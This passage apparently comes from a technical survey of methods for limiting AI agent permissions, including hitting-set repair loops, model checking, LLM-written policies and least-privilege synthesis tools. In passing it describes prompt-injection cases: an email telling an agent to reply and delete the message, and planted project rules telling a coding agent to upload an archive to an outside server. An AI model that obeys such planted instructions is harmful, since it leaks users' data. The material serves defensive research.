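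The loop always ends if the model is finite. Each proposal removes at least one permission from each counterexample on the list. A new counterexample uses only permissions the agent still holds, so it can't already be on the list. A finite set of permissions has finitely many subsets, so the checker eventually runs out of new counterexamples.

The final set of changes, *H*, is also optimal. It is a correction set because the checker found no remaining path. Every correction set must hit all the unsafe sets, including those on the list. Since *H* is the smallest set that hits everything on the list, no correction set can be smaller. This argument needs an exact solver and an exact checker. *H* may leave a path open if the checker misses it, or be larger than necessary if the checker reports a path that doesn't exist.

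The loop never repeats a failed proposal, because the resulting counterexample rules it out. For the agent with 40 permissions, two removals are enough, so the loop never proposes more than two. There are 821 ways to remove at most two of 40 permissions, and 20 of them work, so the loop needs at most 801 counterexamples instead of a million. This limit is much weaker when the smallest repair is large. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that the worst-case running time is exponential, and that speed in practice depends on which missed set the oracle returns.

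### The loop on the support agent

Suppose first that the operator wants the fewest changes, whatever they cost in lost work.

| Round | Permissions removed | Unsafe set returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | *tfe* |
| 2 | *t* | *wfe* |
| 3 | *e* | *tfp* |
| 4 | *f* | none |

In round 2, removing *t*, *f* or *e* would hit the only known counterexample, and the solver happens to pick *t*. In round 3, only *f* and *e* hit both known counterexamples, and the solver picks *e*. By round 4, *f* is the only permission in all three counterexamples. Removing it closes every unsafe path, so the search ends without finding *wfp*. If the solver had picked *f* in round 2, the search would have ended after one counterexample.

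If the operator instead minimizes workflow loss, the same loop finds the other repair. The first counterexample is again *tfe*. Removing *e* hits it with the smallest loss, 20 of every 100 tasks. The checker then returns *tfp*. Removing *e* and *p* hits both sets with the smallest loss, 25 of every 100 tasks, and this policy passes.

The order of the counterexamples affects how many unsafe sets the loop lists here. If the checker first returned *wfp*, the solver would propose removing *p*, for a loss of 5. The checker could then return *wfe*, *tfp* and *tfe* in turn, and the solver would respond by proposing to remove *w*, then *w* and *p*, and finally *e* and *p*. The answer is the same, but the loop lists all four unsafe sets.

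### Cheaper rounds

A smaller counterexample rules out more policies. When closure shows that all five permissions together are unsafe, the program could add the whole set *twfep* to the list, but this would only require the solver to remove at least one of the five. The program can first shrink the set to a minimal unsafe one, such as *tfe*, by dropping permissions as in the proof of Reiter's theorem. Of the 32 possible policies for the support agent, *twfep* rules out one and *tfe* rules out four. Without shrinking, the search for the fewest changes could need five counterexamples instead of three.

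If the solver is stopped early, its latest proposal still gives a lower bound on how many tasks any repair must lose. Each new counterexample only adds a constraint, so the number of tasks lost never falls from one proposal to the next. Suppose the operator already knows that removing *f* works and loses 35 tasks. Once the solver has proposed removing *e*, which loses 20, the operator knows that the best repair loses between 20 and 35. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) describes a modern solver of this kind, which tracks both bounds and stops when they meet.

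Step 2 is NP-hard, so each round can be slow. *Anytime Cooperative Implicit Hitting Set Solving* (2025) describes a variant that accepts any hitting set with a lower total weight than the best repair found so far, instead of finding the lowest-weight one every time. If the proposed set passes the check, it becomes the new best repair. Otherwise, the checker returns another counterexample. When no hitting set with a lower weight exists, the best repair found is optimal.

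Exact minimization can still fail on large systems. *Fixing Privilege Escalations in Cloud Access Control with MaxSAT* (Hu, Wang and colleagues) presents a way to repair cloud accounts in which an attacker could gain sensitive permissions through a chain of smaller ones. Its 1,000 synthetic test cases have hundreds of users, groups and roles and tens of thousands of permissions. To save time, a neural network first generates a fairly small repair, and a MaxSAT solver then looks for the smallest repair within it. This combination fixed 57.6% of the cases within ten minutes each, compared with 21.6% for an earlier tool, and fixed more than the solver alone. The result may not be the smallest possible repair, because the solver searches only within the one the network generated.

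### Bounded model checking

Closure assumes that an agent never loses a capability it has gained, which isn't always true. In Amazon's cloud, for example, an attacker can attach a policy that grants some permissions and denies others. Shevrin and Margalit note that an attacker may therefore give up permissions early to gain more later (*Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, 2023). A checker for such a system has to track the order of events.

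A model checker searches the possible states of a system for a forbidden one. Bounded model checking searches sequences of one length at a time. For each number of steps *k*, the program writes a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when some sequence of *k* steps ends in a forbidden state, and gives it to a SAT solver. If the formula is satisfiable, the solver's values give the sequence, which is the counterexample. If not, the program moves on to *k* + 1. In under a minute, Shevrin and Margalit's tool found attacks of up to five steps in accounts with hundreds of resources.

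The repair loop can use this checker even when the agent gains and loses capabilities during a run, as long as removing a permission never opens an unsafe path.

Finding no unsafe path of up to *k* calls doesn't rule out a longer one. A leak by the support agent takes three calls, so a check of up to two calls would approve all five permissions. Checking up to three calls is enough for runs of any length, because the attacker has only three ingredients to gather and needs no further calls. This holds only if the agent keeps what it has gathered.

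Another way to cover every length is *k*-induction, which Shevrin and Margalit describe. If the program can prove that *k* safe steps in a row are always followed by another safe step, it can stop and conclude that the system will always be safe. For the support agent without *f*, a similar argument takes one step. If no private data has reached the model so far, none of the remaining tools can bring it any on the next call.

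*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies bounded model checking to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each skill lists the capabilities it may use. The checker treats the language model as an adversary that may attempt any call, and searches for a session in which the outside world changes without a matching approved call in the audit log. The bound is typically about 100 calls, the number the system buffers before it checks the log. If the solver finds no violation, no session up to that length contains one. Longer sessions depend on the system's check while the agent is running.

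In Metere's worked example, a skill fetches a web page and summarizes it. An earlier analysis had found that the skill's script wrote to a folder without declaring this, so the operator added that capability to its list of declared capabilities. The solver then took a few seconds to rule out violations in sessions of up to 100 calls. The software that Metere released works without a solver by trying every sequence of calls. With ten capabilities and eight calls, there are about 214 million sequences. With the example's three capabilities and 100 calls, there would be about 10⁶⁰, so only a solver could reach that bound.

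The choice of property matters more for unsafe paths. Metere's check ensures that the agent uses only declared capabilities and that the log records what it does. The support agent could pass this check and still leak the customer list, because the operator has declared *t*, *f* and *e*, and the log would record the email as an approved call. To close unsafe paths, the operator has to use the checker to test instead whether any sequence of approved calls ends in a leak.

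### AutoCedar

The solver in the loop above chooses from a fixed list of changes. Real policies are often text, with conditions on users, files and times, and some recent systems use a language model to write them. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) does this for Cedar, a language for access rules. A Cedar request specifies who wants to do what to which resource, and in what circumstances. A policy consists of rules that permit or forbid requests, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rule.

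AutoCedar settles what the policy must achieve before anyone writes it. A language model translates each sentence of the written requirements into a small formal condition, and a reviewer approves or rejects it. The reviewer can be a person or another language model. The program then calculates a plan from the approved conditions and keeps it fixed. A plan can contain three kinds of requirement:

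- A ceiling is the most that the policy may allow for one type of user, action and resource. The policy must deny everything above it.
- A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow.
- A workflow slice is a set of requests of which the policy must allow at least one.

Let *P* be the set of requests that the policy allows. A ceiling *C* that covers the requests in *S* requires *P* ∩ *S* ⊆ *C*, a floor *F* requires *F* ⊆ *P*, and a workflow slice *G* requires *P* ∩ *G* to be non-empty. Cedar's symbolic compiler turns each requirement into a logical formula and decides it over all possible requests, whereas a test suite would cover only a sample.

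If a check fails, AutoCedar tells the model which way to change the policy, and the model can't pass by weakening the plan instead. The instruction is to tighten the policy if a ceiling fails, because the policy allows too much, and to loosen it if a floor fails, because the policy denies a request it must allow. In both cases, the model also receives a concrete request as a counterexample. If the policy blocks a whole workflow slice, the instruction is to expand it, with no counterexample because no single request is at fault.

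The running example is a musician who shares an album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy, the compiler returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, and AutoCedar issued an instruction to tighten the policy. In a test on requirements for a conference-management system, the first policy stopped reviewers from reading their own submitted reviews. AutoCedar issued an instruction to loosen it, and the second version passed all 79 checks.

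The model has 20 attempts by default. If none passes, AutoCedar returns no policy and reports how many checks still fail.

Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on CedarBench, their collection of 221 tasks with ready-made plans. It found a passing policy for every task with both models they tried, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, each task took fewer than three attempts and cost less than five cents. They also varied the feedback on 100 of the tasks, using GPT-5.5.

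| What the model received | Tasks solved out of 100 | Average failed checks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task description, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 |
| Description and plan, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
| Repeated attempts with the verifier's own messages | 94 | 0.10 |
| Repeated attempts with AutoCedar's full feedback | 100 | 0 |

Seeing the plan brought the failed policies much closer to passing but didn't increase the number that passed. Most of the gain in solved tasks came from repeated checking, and AutoCedar's more specific feedback accounted for the last six.

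### What AutoCedar guarantees

If AutoCedar returns a policy, the compiler has certified that the policy meets every requirement in the plan and never causes a runtime error on the requests the plan covers. This does not guarantee that the plan is right. To test whether the plans were right, Vatsa and colleagues wrote 200 cases with a known correct policy and gave AutoCedar only the requirements and the vocabulary. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the right requests in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

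Three of the other 22 runs didn't finish. The remaining 19 produced policies that passed every check but were wrong because of errors in the plan. In 17 of them, a floor required the policy to allow requests that the correct policy denies. This is the worse kind of error for security, because the verifier then rejects any policy that denies those requests.

The guarantee also doesn't cover minimality. Every policy that meets a plan must contain all of the plan's floors, and Vatsa and colleagues show that the floors joined together satisfy any plan that AutoCedar calculates itself. The joined floors are therefore the least permissive policy for such a plan. AutoCedar may return a more permissive one, because the model can allow or deny any request between the floors and the ceilings. Its search is only necessary for plans from elsewhere, such as those in CedarBench, which can include workflow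 slices.

Ceilings also apply to single requests, whereas an unsafe path combines several. A ceiling can stop the support agent from emailing strangers, but an operator can't use it to find out that *t*, *f* and *e* are dangerous together. The operator could first use the hitting-set loop to decide which permissions to remove, then write that decision into the ceilings.

### Why a language model makes less steady progress

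A solver can't propose a policy that fails an earlier counterexample, because each counterexample becomes a constraint. A language model reads the counterexample as text and may bring back an old failure while fixing the latest one. Vatsa and colleagues call the property that the language model lacks "monotone elimination of prior failures". AutoCedar checks every new policy against the whole plan and warns the model when its repairs start to cycle, but it can't force the model to make progress.

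The proof that the loop ends therefore no longer applies, which is why AutoCedar needs a limit on attempts. The operator also learns less from a failed search. If an exact solver finds no set of changes that hits every counterexample, then no repair exists, but a repair may still exist when a language model runs out of attempts. The proof of optimality also fails, because the model doesn't have to propose the policy with the smallest changes first. Any policy that passes is still as trustworthy as before, because its trustworthiness depends only on the checker.

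Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025) tested *CloudFix*, which uses a language model to repair Amazon cloud policies, on 282 faulty policies from a user forum. A solver checks each attempted repair against a list of requests that the policy must allow or deny, and identifies the rules responsible for any errors. When CloudFix reaches its limit, it returns the attempt that handled the most requests correctly. That may be convenient for a developer, but the returned policy may still allow a request on the "deny" list. AutoCedar returns nothing when its search fails, which is safer for closing unsafe paths. Even a complete repair by CloudFix may allow a dangerous request that nobody listed, because the solver checks only the listed requests.

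*RegoMender* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses several cooperating language-model agents to repair policies in Rego, another policy language. The agents receive feedback from a syntax checker and a test suite, and undo their changes when they get stuck. On 1,159 real defects, 77.9% of the repairs passed the tests, which is weaker evidence than a proof. In 698 of these cases, fixing the first type of error exposed another type, so a single round of feedback would often not have been enough.

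The same loop can produce policy code for agents. *NOMOS* (2026) describes VeriGuard, a system in which a verifier returns counterexamples until it can prove that the code meets its specification. A language model still translates the agent's data into the policy's terms at run time, and the proof doesn't cover that step. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies proof-guided repair to individual tool calls that a policy has refused, rather than to the policy itself.

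### What counterexamples save, and what they can't add

In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) used an experiment without a language model to measure how much counterexamples help. The task was to repair small programs built as trees of logic gates. A program with *d* inputs has *d* − 1 gates, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR, and all of them start as AND. The repair program may change only certain gates to make the outputs match a hidden table of correct outputs. When it submits a candidate, the checker either accepts the candidate or returns an input for which the candidate's output is wrong, along with the right output.

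Lu compared two search methods that go through the candidates in the same order. The blind method submits each candidate in turn until one passes. The guided method also stores the counterexamples and skips any candidate that contradicts one of them. Lu ran both methods on every reachable target in 16 different orders, which gave 36,864 pairs of runs.

| Inputs | Gates that may change | Reachable targets | Average checker calls, blind | Average checker calls, guided |
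|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | bottom row | 9 | 5 | 2.94 |
| 4 | all | 27 | 14 | 4.27 |
| 8 | bottom row | 81 | 41 | 5.56 |
| 8 | all | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.42 |

The blind method tries about half of the candidates on average. The guided method's averages are close to the number of times the list can be halved before one candidate is left, which is about 11 for 2,187 candidates. Its worst run took 35 calls.

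These figures count only calls to the checker. The guided method still has to compare each candidate with the stored counterexamples, and Lu's program built all the candidates in advance. The reduction in total computing time is therefore smaller, and Lu doesn't report it. Counterexamples help most when each check is slow, such as a long model-checking run or a person's review. Lu also cautions that blind search is a weak baseline, so the experiment doesn't show how guided search compares with modern synthesis tools.

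Both methods reached the same targets. A correct program gives the right output on every input, so no true counterexample can contradict it, and the guided method never skips it. Both methods therefore end with the first correct program in the order. Counterexamples speed up the search without adding any new programs to it.

Only a change in what the repair program may edit can make more targets reachable. With eight inputs, permission to change every gate instead of only the bottom row increased the number of reachable targets from 81 to 2,187. Lu also proves that some targets are unreachable without this permission. One such target outputs 1 if all the inputs in the left half are 1 or all those in the right half are 1. If the left inputs are all 1 and the right inputs are all 0, the correct output is 1. But the right half of the tree can produce only 0, whatever its gates are, so the whole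 program outputs 0 if the top gate has to remain AND.

The same limit applies to permissions. Suppose the operator of the support agent may remove only *w* and *p*, because other teams control the rest. The first counterexample might be *tfe*, which contains neither, so the solver immediately reports that no allowed repair exists. A language model with the same restriction could use up all 20 attempts without finding that out. More counterexamples would not help, because the operator needs authority over *t*, *f* or *e*.

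## How can one tell which permissions a task needs?

The repairs so far relied on a table listing which permissions each of the support agent's tasks uses. In a real deployment, somebody has to build that table. This is harder for an agent than for an ordinary program, because the agent chooses its own calls and may do the same task differently each time.

A sufficient grant is a set of permissions that lets the agent complete a given task. It is minimal if removing any one permission would make the task impossible. Least-privilege synthesis means computing a minimal sufficient grant automatically.

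### Removing little and granting little

Least-privilege synthesis finds a minimal sufficient grant, which allows as little as possible while still letting the agent do its task. This is easy to confuse with computing a minimal correction set, which removes as little as possible while closing every unsafe path. Whether the two lead to the same policy depends on the agent's job. The table compares them for the support agent, using the correction that removes both outlets, *e* and *p*.

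| Job | Minimal sufficient grant | Is that grant safe? | Effect of removing *e* and *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort tickets, research on stored web pages, answer staff questions | *t*, *w*, *f* | yes | leaves exactly this grant |
| Sort tickets only | *t* | yes | leaves *w* and *f* as well, which the job doesn't need |
| All six kinds of task | all five | no | loses 25 of every 100 tasks |
| Answer billing tickets by emailing account details | *t*, *f*, *e* | no | makes the job impossible |

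A policy can be both safe and sufficient exactly when some minimal sufficient grant is safe. If a safe set of permissions is enough for the job, removing unneeded permissions one at a time leaves a minimal sufficient grant, which is safe because every subset of a safe set is safe. For an agent that only sorts tickets, any set that contains *t* and nothing outside *t*, *w* and *f* is safe and sufficient. A smaller set reduces the blast radius, which is what an attacker who took control of the agent could reach through its permissions. A larger set may let the agent do tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

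The conflict in the third row disappears if the operator grants permissions for one task at a time. Each of the six kinds of task has a safe grant, so the agent could do all 100 tasks without holding an unsafe set, whereas with the best correction of its standing permissions it could no longer do 25 of them. This only works if each task starts with an empty context and the agent can't leave notes for itself. Otherwise, an instruction the agent read while sorting tickets could take effect later, when it emails a file to a client. The operator also has to know which permissions each task needs.

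### MiniScope: from a plan to a grant

One source of evidence is the agent's own plan. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use it together with groupings that online services already publish. Services such as Gmail support OAuth, a protocol that lets an app act on a user's account without learning the password. The app receives one or more scopes, and each scope permits a set of methods, such as listing messages or deleting them. MiniScope works as follows:

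1. It reads from each service's public documentation which methods each scope permits.
2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, in which one scope is above another if it permits all of the other's methods and more.
3. The agent turns the user's request into a plan, which lists the calls it intends to make.
4. A solver picks the cheapest set of scopes that permits every call in the plan.
5. The user approves or refuses any scope that the agent doesn't already have. A checker outside the language model then blocks every call beyond the approved scopes.

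Step 4 is an integer program. Let *x*(*v*) be 1 if the grant includes scope *v* and 0 otherwise. The program minimizes the sum of cost(*v*) × *x*(*v*) over all scopes. For each call in the plan, the sum of *x*(*v*) over the scopes that permit that call must be at least 1. These constraints have the same form as those in the program for correction sets, where each constraint requires the operator to break an unsafe set.

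The solver penalizes a scope according to how many methods it permits. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can permit more methods than necessary. Suppose the narrowest scope for one call also permits one other method, and the narrowest scope for a second call also permits two further methods. Together they permit five methods. If a third scope permits both calls and only two other methods, the solver will choose it instead. Such choices are common in Google Calendar, where scopes on different branches of the hierarchy permit 24 of the 37 methods. A scope's name is also a poor guide to how many methods it permits, since the scope for reading events permits fewer than the scope for reading public events.

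Counting methods is a rough measure, because the sum counts a method twice if two chosen scopes both permit it. For example, two scopes that permit three methods each, but only four in total, would count as six, so the solver would choose a single scope that permits five. Operators can replace the cost function without changing the rest of the program.

Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Slack, which has 247 methods. They also gave five language models the same plans and scope lists and asked for the least-privileged choice. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open-weight models did so in 20% to 34%. The models did worst when the hierarchy was deep or a request involved several applications. On average, GPT-5's choices permitted 3% to 12%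 more methods than the solver's, depending on the kind of request. These models are now more than a year old, but the solver also has the advantage of adding only 1% to 6% to the agent's running time.

The researchers also applied the solver to nine connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found that six requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, offered only to read email but requested scopes that also permitted changing and deleting it.

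MiniScope minimizes permissions for the plan it receives, but another plan may need less authority. If an internal file and a stored web page both answer a staff question, a plan that reads the file needs *f*, while one that reads the page needs only *w*. Given the first plan, MiniScope keeps *f* because it does not compare alternative plans. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends comparing adequate plans by the authority they require before minimizing permissions for any one of them.

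An attacker can also influence the plan. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, an email contains instructions for the agent to reply and then delete the message. The new plan needs full access to the account, so the user sees an unexpected permission request and can refuse it. But a malicious call within the approved scopes would go through. The integer program also has no constraint against dangerous combinations, so it would return a grant for *t*, *f* and *e* if the plan used all three.

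### PRISM: removing tools to see what happens

An agent's plan lists the tools it intends to use, but the agent might not need them all. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests which ones it needs by removing tools in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the agent's environment that can be reset after each run.

They describe the available tools by a mask *m*, which has a 1 for each tool that the agent may call and a 0 for each of the others. Let *Y* be 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails. The necessity of tool *j* for task *τ*, when the agent also has the tools in a set *S*, is:

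N(*j* | *τ*, *S*) = Pr[*Y* = 1 | do(*m*_S = 1, *m*_j = 1), *τ*] − Pr[*Y* = 1 | do(*m*_S = 1, *m*_j = 0), *τ*]

This is the agent's chance of success with the tool minus its chance without it. The word "do" means the experimenter sets the mask instead of observing which tools the agent happens to use. A necessity near 1 means the task depends on the tool, and a necessity near 0 means the agent can do without it.

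Removing a tool and measuring how often the task still succeeds can give a different answer from counting calls to that tool. In one case, an operations assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in a set of logs and file a bug report. It succeeded in 93% of runs with all its tools, but in only 5% without the tool for reading cloud files and 8% without the tool for creating reports. Removing the command-line terminal made no measurable difference, even though the assistant had used it to search the logs in 31% of its runs with full access. Without the terminal, it read copies of the logs in cloud storage. An operator who judged need by past use would have kept the terminal, which an attacker could use.

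Testing every mask is impossible, because 47 tools have about 140 trillion combinations. PRISM therefore tests a few and predicts the rest:

1. It runs 512 sandbox experiments per benchmark. It favors masks whose outcome is hard to predict, masks with many high-risk tools and masks with few tools overall.
2. It trains a neural network on the outcomes to predict the chance of success from the task description and the mask.
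3. It groups similar tasks into roles that share a mask, since a separate grant for every task would be hard for people to review.
4. For each role, it searches for masks with a small blast radius among those with a high enough predicted success rate.
5. When a new task arrives, a classifier assigns it to a role using only its description. If the classifier is unsure, the agent gets the tools that the two likeliest roles have in common, and the user must approve any others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

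For step 4, PRISM draws a graph of the tools. An arrow runs from one tool to another if the first tool's output has the right type for a required input of the second, or if values from the first tool's output often turned up in the second tool's input during test runs. Let *H* be the set of high-risk tools, such as those that send data or execute commands. The blast radius from an entry tool *a* is the share of *H* that an attacker can reach from *a* through permitted tools:

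BR(*m*, *a*) = |Reach(*a*, *m*) ∩ *H*| / |*H*|

PRISM assumes that the attacker will enter through whichever tool gives the largest blast radius, so it looks for the mask that makes this radius as small as possible.

Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks. The last row of the table comes from 486 injection cases in one of those benchmarks.

| Measure | Full access | PRISM |
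|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| Tools per role | 45.7 | 9.9 |
| Blast radius | 100% | 15.9% |
| Injection cases in which the agent took a high-risk action | 58.2% | 6.1% |

PRISM cut the number of tools per role by 78.3%, and agents with these restrictions completed 78.2% of tasks. Agents with every tool completed 79.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With perfect assignment of tasks to roles, the restricted agents would have completed 79.0%.

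The figures are averages over GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, all of which date from 2024. A stronger model would probably complete more tasks with full access. It might also need fewer tools, because it could find more ways around a missing one. The four models had similar success rates, but they are too old for us to infer how much a current agent's success rate would fall with fewer tools.

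The predictions were also less reliable when the agent had few tools, which matters most because it is closer to what PRISM's final grants look like. The network predicted necessity correctly in 88.7% of cases when only one or two tools were missing, but in 81.4% when the agent had 20% to 40% of its tools. Counting calls did much worse, at 66.8% and 55.4% respectively.

The number of tools was a poor measure of danger. When the researchers left out the search for a small blast radius, the success rate hardly changed, but the blast radius rose from 15.9% to 27.3%. But a small blast radius doesn't guarantee that every unsafe path is closed. If the mask leaves only email out of a company's 20 high-risk tools, the blast radius is at most 5%, yet an agent that can also read tickets and internal files could still leak the customer list. Most of the injections that still succeeded were in tasks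 that needed to change something. Least privilege can't help there because the task needs the same permission as the attack.

### Aletheia: testing the permissions that a rule requests

Similar experiments can expose malicious instructions. Many software projects contain files, known as rules, that tell coding agents how to work on them. An attacker who can edit a rule can make an agent request permissions it doesn't need. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests each requested permission by removing it and keeping the others.

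In their example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function. The project's rule tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. Aletheia proceeds as follows:

1. A language model translates the rule into separate permissions. Here they are to read the archive, to run the file-transfer program and to connect to the server.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox with all three permissions, and a set of tests checks that the renamed function works. The tests must come from a source other than the rule, or an attacker could make the upload part of the definition of success.
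3. Aletheia restores the project to its original state and runs the task again without the first permission. It repeats this for each of the others, always starting from the full set.
4. It calls a permission unnecessary if the full run and the restricted run both pass the tests and the restricted sandbox really allowed less. It flags the rule if at least one permission is unnecessary.

The last condition in step 4 matters because permissions can overlap. If another permission lets the agent read the whole folder that contains the archive, the agent can still read the archive after its specific permission is removed, so a successful run doesn't show that the task can be done without reading it. The agent receives the original rule in every run, including the instruction to upload, because deleting the instruction would change what the agent is trying to do as well as what it is allowed to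 do.

Aletheia flagged all 314 attack rules in the test and 3 of 85 harmless ones. On the harmless rules, it averaged 44.35 seconds and $0.22 per rule. But Shi and colleagues used only one model, GPT-5.5, and one task, renaming a function. That task needs very little access, so almost any extra request looks unnecessary. A legitimate rule that helps with publishing software might fail this test, so the low rate of false alarms may not carry over to other tasks.

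*SkillScope* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to the skills that agents load. Its program replays a task with one action removed to check whether the task needs it, and separately asks a language model whether the user's request authorized that action. It reports an action that fails either check, since an action can be useful for a task without the user having agreed to it. Of 68,312 public skills, 6,590 (about 10%) contained such actions. On 200 skills that people had labeled, the program's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 94.53%. Adding conditions to the flagged actions made them run outside their proper tasks 88.56% less often.

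### Why removing one permission at a time can mislead

Shi and colleagues point out that two permissions can each be unnecessary when the agent needs at least one of them. Take again the report from internal files that readers would accept either by email or as a web page. If the agent never fails by chance, Luo and colleagues' formula gives these values:

| Permission tested | Other permissions available | Success with it | Success without it | Necessity |
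|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | *e*, *p* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *e* | *f*, *p* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *p* | *f*, *e* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *e* | *f* | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The fourth row shows that *e* becomes necessary once *p* is removed. An operator who tested each permission separately would conclude from the first three rows that both can be removed, leaving the agent no way to deliver the report. Whether a permission is necessary therefore depends on what else the agent holds, which is why the formula includes *S* and why PRISM also tests masks with many tools missing. Aletheia only has to find one unnecessary permission to flag a rule, so it doesn't need to determine whether several can be removed together.

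An operator can find a minimal grant by removing permissions one at a time and running the task after each removal. If the task fails, the operator restores that permission before removing the next one. Otherwise, the permission stays out. This takes no more runs than testing each permission separately. The result can depend on the order. For the report, dropping *e* first leaves *f* and *p*, while dropping *p* first leaves *f* and *e*. Both grants are minimal and neither contains the other, a situation that *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines.

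The procedure is the same one that shrinks an unsafe set to a minimal one. It also assumes monotonicity, which here means that an extra tool never prevents the agent from completing a task. Luo and colleagues found a few cases in which extra tools lowered the success rate by giving the model more options, so the assumption is only approximately true.

### What one run can prove

If a run succeeds without a permission, the agent can do the task without it, at least as far as the tests can detect. A failed run is much weaker evidence that the permission is needed. Shi and colleagues note that the agent may have chosen a bad plan, used up its budget or failed for a reason unrelated to the missing permission. Aletheia therefore never treats a failure as proof that a permission is necessary.

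In Luo and colleagues' tests, even agents with every tool failed about one task in five. Suppose an agent has a one-in-five chance of failing any run, and an operator tests ten unnecessary permissions once each. The chance that at least one will look necessary is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the operator instead restores a permission only after three failures in a row, the chance falls to about 8%. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, so repetition helps less if the agent always makes the same mistake on a difficult task.

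When removals accumulate, a chance failure leaves the agent with more permissions than it needs but doesn't stop it from doing its work. A gap in the tests can lead the operator to remove a permission the task requires. For example, if the tests for a billing task check that the agent looked up the account but not that it replied to the customer, the operator will remove email and discover the mistake only when customers complain.

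### Predicting the grant from the task description

Experiments suit tasks that recur. For a new task, an operator can try to predict the grant from the written request at the moment someone assigns the work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tests a system that grants a permission only if three sources agree:

- A role ceiling lists everything that the agent's department may ever use.
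- A classifier reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
- A few prohibition rules remove one permission from certain dangerous pairs, such as reading a database and making web requests.

The classifier is a small language model with 355 million parameters. It gives each of 15 permissions a score between 0 and 1, and riskier permissions need a higher score. The recommended thresholds are 0.8 for high-risk, 0.6 for medium-risk and 0.4 for low-risk permissions.

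Noyan used 600 task descriptions from an imaginary company with six departments, 500 for training and 100 for testing. Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, then scored each method by the share of the total weight it removed. Role ceilings alone removed 27.9%, and ceilings combined with the classifier removed 84.4%. This shows how much of a role's access a single task leaves unused. But the score also counts the removal of permissions that the task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

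The combined system took at least one necessary permission from 23% of the tasks. The classifier alone did so for 21%, and the ceilings accounted for the rest. Noyan also gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the list of permissions and six examples and asked it to make the same predictions. With both models at slightly lower thresholds, they made different mistakes:

| Model | Tasks that lost a necessary permission | Tasks that got an unnecessary permission |
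|---|---|---|
| Small trained classifier | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 42% |

Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a system fit for use should remove a necessary permission from fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needs. No setting of either model met both conditions.

The classifier reads the request before the agent starts work, so a malicious web page the agent opens later can't widen the grant, but text the user has pasted into the request can. Noyan therefore measured what would happen if an attacker got past the classifier and only the ceilings and the prohibition rules remained. In three departments, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions. They also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics.

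Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't use both permissions in the forbidden pair. They failed because their department's ceiling contained the pair, and the rule removed the one permission they needed. With the small classifier, the same rules removed nothing because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. The support agent has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a ban on combinations blocks legitimate tasks when permissions are standing but may block none when each task gets its own grant. Noyan's rules and the correct answers for the test tasks came from the same company policy, which made agreement between them more likely.

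### Can a language model write the grant itself?

A simpler approach would be to ask the agent's own language model which permissions it needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests this with AuthBench, a set of 120 tasks for command-line agents. Given the instruction and the environment, the model must write a policy stating which files the agent may read, change or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Programs then check whether the agent can complete the task under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) has an unrelated benchmark, also called AuthBench, with 100 tasks and 634 attempted calls that the system should block.

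The leading models often left out permissions that the task needed and granted unnecessary or sensitive ones in the same policy. Telling them to be more cautious or more generous would therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the other. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) concludes that authority can't be treated as a single scale with one correct setting. More reasoning time didn't solve the problem either. It made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, so some settled on policies that were too broad and others on ones that were too restrictive.

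Models chose permissions better when they split the work into two steps. The model first simulates the task and lists everything it might need, then reviews each entry and removes those the task doesn't justify. For models that tended to grant too little, this raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8%, and it made attacks less successful on every model tested. A likely reason is that a model writing the policy in one pass has to do two different jobs at once, finding every necessary permission and rejecting every unnecessary one.

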